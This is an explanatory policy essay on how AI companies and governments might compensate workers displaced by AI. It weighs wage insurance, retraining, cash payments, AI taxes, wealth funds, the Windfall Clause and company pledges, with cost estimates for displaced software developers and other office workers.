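*Wage insurance* covers some of that later loss by paying part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. The United States has tried it for workers over 50 who lost jobs to imports, offering half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year. A developer whose pay fell from $136,000 to $102,000 would have received nothing, because the scheme excluded anyone earning more than $50,000 in the new job. Without that limit, the developer would have received $10,000 towards a two-year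 loss of $68,000.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites American evidence that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself, because the government collected more income tax and paid less in unemployment benefits, but it also notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Even a generous scheme would miss the group that has lost most in software so far, graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

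A scheme only for workers who lose their jobs to AI would also be difficult to run, because its administrators would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. A scheme for anyone who loses a job avoids this problem but costs more.

Existing schemes miss many people. In an ordinary year, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by imports, did little for the towns hit by Chinese competition. In their early work on those towns, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker raised payments from the programme by about 23 cents a person and disability payments by about $8. The programme stopped taking new applicants in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

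### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for retraining, and it worked better for the people it reached than its reputation suggests. Government investigators decided the applications, and some were more lenient than others. Because groups of workers were assigned to investigators largely by chance, the economist Benjamin Hyman could compare approved workers with similar workers who were refused. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, even though they gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. By the end of the decade, however, their annual earnings were no higher than those of the workers who were refused.

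An average gain of $5,000 a year makes training worthwhile, but it is only about a seventh of what a displaced developer might lose. The gain also faded at a time when machines' abilities were expanding much more slowly than AI's are now.

Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, and finds short courses tied to particular employers more promising. Such courses work by training people for jobs that employers already need to fill. They would be much harder to run for hundreds of thousands of people at once, or when nobody knows which jobs AI will do in three years. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) suggests a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand selected programmes to see whether they still worked.

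Governments could also pay employers to do the training. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass to give employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee. This would directly address software firms' incentive to leave the training of juniors to their competitors, although $10,000 is small next to a junior developer's salary.

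### Cash payments

Cash payments don't require anyone to prove why they lost a job or to guess which skills will last. In a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. Including the payments, they were still roughly $10,000 a year better off. They didn't find noticeably better jobs, although the money gave them more freedom to wait for them.

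The trial is good evidence that people don't stop working when they receive a modest income for a few years. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent payment, or about people who have lost their profession. For a developer who has lost $34,000 a year, $12,000 would make up about a third of the loss.

Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects in taxes. Most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing to AI. This would be a poor way to compensate one profession, but it makes more sense the more professions AI affects. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei supports considering a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

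### Taxes on AI

Amodei would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Economists have also proposed a *token tax*, a charge on the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI companies' customers would then pay according to how much they use the models.

The translation example shows why it can be hard to raise enough compensation through taxes. Nearly all the gain went to the buyers, so a tax on the AI company would have raised almost nothing. To collect the $29,300 that the translators lost, the government would have to tax each of the 141 manuals about $208. That would raise the price by about 40 percent, and some buyers would stop ordering, so translators would lose more work.

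A general consumption tax, such as a value-added tax, would reach the buyers without singling out translations. Almost every rich country except the United States has one. Anthropic also points out that governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. So if AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue could fall as a share of the economy just when more people need support.

The best tax may change as AI spreads. According to Anthropic, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think a token tax could work while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources, taxing computing hardware might work better, though it would discourage investment. Anthropic wants governments to study these taxes seriously even though they would reduce its revenue and profit.

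### Public wealth funds

A government could also own part of the AI companies through a *public wealth fund*, which holds shares for citizens and pays them some of the returns. OpenAI has called for a fund that would include people who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to the American public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own proposed gift at 1 to 5 percent and reports that the company had been discussing the plan with White House officials for over a year. Altman also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss public ownership, and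 President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back".

Suppose the companies were worth $3 trillion together and gave 5 percent of their shares to a fund. The fund would hold $150 billion of shares, and if it paid out 4 percent a year, it would distribute $6 billion annually. That is about $18 a year for each American. If the money went only to displaced workers, it would cover a loss of $34,000 a year for about 176,000 people.

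A fund that gives everyone an equal share spreads AI's profits, but compensates the people who lose only incidentally. It would be generous only if the shares rose enormously in value. That could happen if AI takes over most work, which is also when people would need the money most.

Anthropic prefers to start with personal investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. It acknowledges that these would not help people who lose their jobs soon. A $5,000 government deposit growing by 5 percent a year would take about 40 years to reach $35,000, roughly what a displaced developer loses in a year.

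### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that AI companies promise early on to give away part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
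|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion:

$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

The promise is cheap to make early because such profits are unlikely. If a company has a 1 percent chance of earning them and heavily discounts distant costs, the promise costs it about $650 million today. That is only about 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Once a company is close to earning trillions, the same promise would cost far more, and shareholders would have good reason to resist it.

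The clause's main weakness for displaced developers is its profit threshold. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million. An entire profession could lose its work long before the clause paid out much.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than a pledge by companies. But they argue that a pledge needs the agreement of individual companies instead of a political majority, and that it can send money abroad. They also worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying.

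### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a binding rule of a similar kind. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake had earned $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion.

OpenAI abolished the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave its investors ordinary shares, whose value has no limit. In exchange, the nonprofit received its stake of about a quarter of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

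The nonprofit may get more from this arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, because the nonprofit's shares gain value from the start, whereas the cap would have given it nothing until investors had made a hundredfold return. It would probably get less if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income, because the cap would then have given the nonprofit nearly everything above the limit. Because OpenAI's mission is about AGI, a promise to share mattered most in the second case. Neither arrangement reserved any money for displaced workers.

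### What the companies have paid and promised

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had announced a good deal of spending related to AI's effects on society, but little of it was for people who had lost work.

| Status | Organisation | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | OpenAI Foundation | $100 million | Grants to American community groups |
| Awarded | OpenAI | £1 million | AI training for young people in Britain |
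| Committed | Anthropic | $200 million | Research on policies for AI's economic effects |
| Committed | Anthropic | $150 million | Year-long fellowships at American nonprofits |
| Expected within a year | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Disease research, jobs, AI resilience and communities |

The OpenAI Foundation gave its $100 million to nonprofits in several rounds. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 organisations in December 2025 and $9.5 million after that. The latest $50 million supports community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These are worthwhile causes, but a laid-off programmer benefits only if they happen to use one of the services.

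The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $1 billion across several areas, including jobs and economic impact. Its $25 billion commitment is for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. In October 2026, none of the three priority programmes on its website was named for jobs.

Anthropic's fellowship scheme, Claude Corps, pays people directly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, reports that 1,000 fellows will each earn $85,000 for a year and don't need a degree. This would be an excellent offer for a graduate who can't find a developer job, but there are only 1,000 places, and fellows need to find other work after a year. In *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), Anthropic accepts a responsibility to invest directly in "the workers absorbing the change", which goes further than Amodei's duty to be honest.

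The $200 million research fund pays for studies and trials. Anthropic mostly wants to support projects costing $5 million to $30 million, including trials of guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and of long-term cash payments large enough to live on. Participants in those trials could benefit a great deal, but everyone else would have to wait for a government to adopt whatever worked.

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are also among the partners in RAISE US, along with Amazon and Microsoft. The nonprofit has more than $500 million for retraining and is starting in four states, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026). Their donations could eventually far exceed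 everything in the table, but the founders haven't promised them to displaced workers.

### What they have asked governments to do

The companies' most ambitious ideas are suggestions to governments. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it gave grants to 14 outside projects to develop such ideas.

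Anthropic's framework is more specific. It matches policies to the American unemployment rate:

- At about 5 percent, the government would introduce wage insurance, training grants, investment accounts and tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy their staff.
- At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support workers in the hardest-hit industries. Anthropic would also accept rules that slow the pace of displacement, if they applied to every company.
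- Above any previous peak, it would need new taxes and permanent ways of sharing income, such as a basic income or a wealth fund.

The national unemployment rate is a poor trigger for helping a single profession such as software development. If all 1.7 million American developers lost their jobs and none found another, the rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The country would still be in or near the 5 percent scenario, while special help for hard-hit industries starts in the next scenario. Anthropic also wants governments to watch other signals, including wages and labour's share of income, but these are national averages too. A trigger for each occupation would detect such a collapse much earlier.

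Anthropic writes in the framework that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it doesn't name a sum. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard. This is reasonable, since a company that paid alone would have less to spend on competing. But until a government acts, this position leaves displaced workers with no payment they can claim.

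### A rough estimate of the cost

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. It starts with the official figures for American software developers and assumes that AI displaces a tenth of them, who then find work at a quarter less pay:

1,717,800 × 10% × $135,980 × 25% ≈ $5.8 billion a year

Suppose the same happens across office work. About 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, most of them in offices. If each displaced worker loses a quarter of the national median wage of $50,980, that is about $12,700 a year per worker.

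OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion. AI companies' revenues have grown fast since then, so the table also compares the cost with a round figure of $100 billion.

| Who is displaced | People | Yearly loss | Share of $20 billion | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of developers | 172,000 | $5.8 billion | 29% | 6% |
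| A tenth of the most exposed workers | 3.7 million | $47 billion | 236% | 47% |
| Half of the most exposed workers | 18.6 million | $236 billion | 1,182% | 236% |

The AI industry could plausibly compensate the displaced developers. Anthropic's two commitments total $350 million, about 6 percent of the cost for one year. A scheme as large as the old trade programme would spend about $700 million a year, or roughly $4,100 per displaced developer. The loss in the last row is more than any AI company could pay, but it is only about 5 percent of what the US government collects in taxes.

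Revenue also overstates what the companies can afford, because they spend most of it, and sometimes more than all of it, on computing and staff. Altman described OpenAI's revenue in April as "relatively small" compared with the computing it was buying. A company that had to hand over 29 percent of its revenue would probably raise its prices or build less.

The real cost could be much higher or lower. If the 18.6 million people found no work, they would lose about four times as much. If another tenth of developers lost their jobs every year, the yearly cost would reach about $29 billion by the fifth year. The cost would be lower if a government replaced only half of each person's loss, or paid nothing to people above a certain income, which would exclude most developers. The estimate also excludes administrative costs and any payments to people who would have changed jobs anyway.

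### Workers in other countries

A promise to benefit all of humanity covers developers in India, where the technology industry employs more than five million people, many of them writing software for foreign clients. If AI displaced 500,000 of them and each lost $3,000 a year, compensating them would cost $1.5 billion a year. That is about a quarter of the cost of compensating American developers, for nearly three times as many people.

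India would find it hard to collect that money from those who gained. If a bank in New York replaces its contractors in Bengaluru with Claude, the bank saves money in New York and Anthropic makes a sale in the United States. The American government can tax both companies, while India loses the contractors' income tax. Some tax reformers want to tax companies where their customers are instead of where they record their profits. That would help India tax AI used by Indian firms, but here the customer is American.

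Nearly all the proposals are limited to one country. Anthropic wrote its framework for the United States because it is an American company and Americans use Claude most, though it considers the principles global. A public wealth fund would pay American citizens. Only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites, so many governments could not easily distribute the money even if they received it.

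Company money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. Anthropic describes its $200 million research fund as global. OpenAI's £1 million in Britain, announced in November 2026 as part of its partnership with the King's Trust, is meant to train up to 25,000 young people, or £40 each. These sums are tiny compared with the possible losses, and they fund research and training rather than replacing lost income.

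The Windfall Clause, a pledge proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, is the only instrument here designed to pay people in any country. The $488 billion in their example would give each person about $49 a year if it were shared equally among 10 billion people. It would do far more if it went first to people who had lost their work or were very poor. Even then, a translator in Nairobi would receive money only if a foreign company had signed the pledge and somebody chose to send the money there.

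### Offering work instead of money

People who lose their jobs lose not only income but the work itself, which money may not replace. Anthropic writes that "there is dignity in work" and that financial support is necessary but not enough.

Paid research posts are one alternative, and Anthropic already offers a few to experts in philosophy, economics, law and related fields. It advertises its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post at $100,000 to $167,000 for four months alongside its research teams. The pay is generous and the problems may well be absorbing, but four months of work can't replace a career. Fellows may also be helping to automate their own fields, because part of the job is to turn their expertise into tests of how well Claude reasons.

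A better offer to mathematicians would be long-term posts at universities, where they could choose their own questions and explain AI's proofs to other people. A thousand posts at $120,000 each would cost $120 million a year, less than Anthropic has committed to Claude Corps. An endowment of $3 billion, paying out 4 percent a year, could fund them permanently. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June 2026. An endowment would also keep the posts funded if the company later changed its mind.

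These posts would better suit people who mainly want to understand mathematics than people who want to be the first to prove something. They would also help young mathematicians more than cash would, because a doctoral student could finish training and stay in the field.

The nearest equivalent for junior developers is an apprenticeship. A company or government could pay experienced engineers to teach beginners on real projects, even when AI could finish them sooner. The research fund invites trials of this to find out whether mentoring can still build expertise once AI does the junior work. If AI later overtakes senior developers too, the apprentices will have spent several more years preparing for jobs that no longer exist.

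Anthropic is also interested in paying displaced people to work in schools, libraries, parks and community health. Many of these services are short of staff, so the public would benefit as well. A former programmer might come to enjoy teaching children more than writing code. But someone who loved programming would still have lost it, and a scheme that offered only one kind of work would be least helpful to people who cared deeply about their old jobs.
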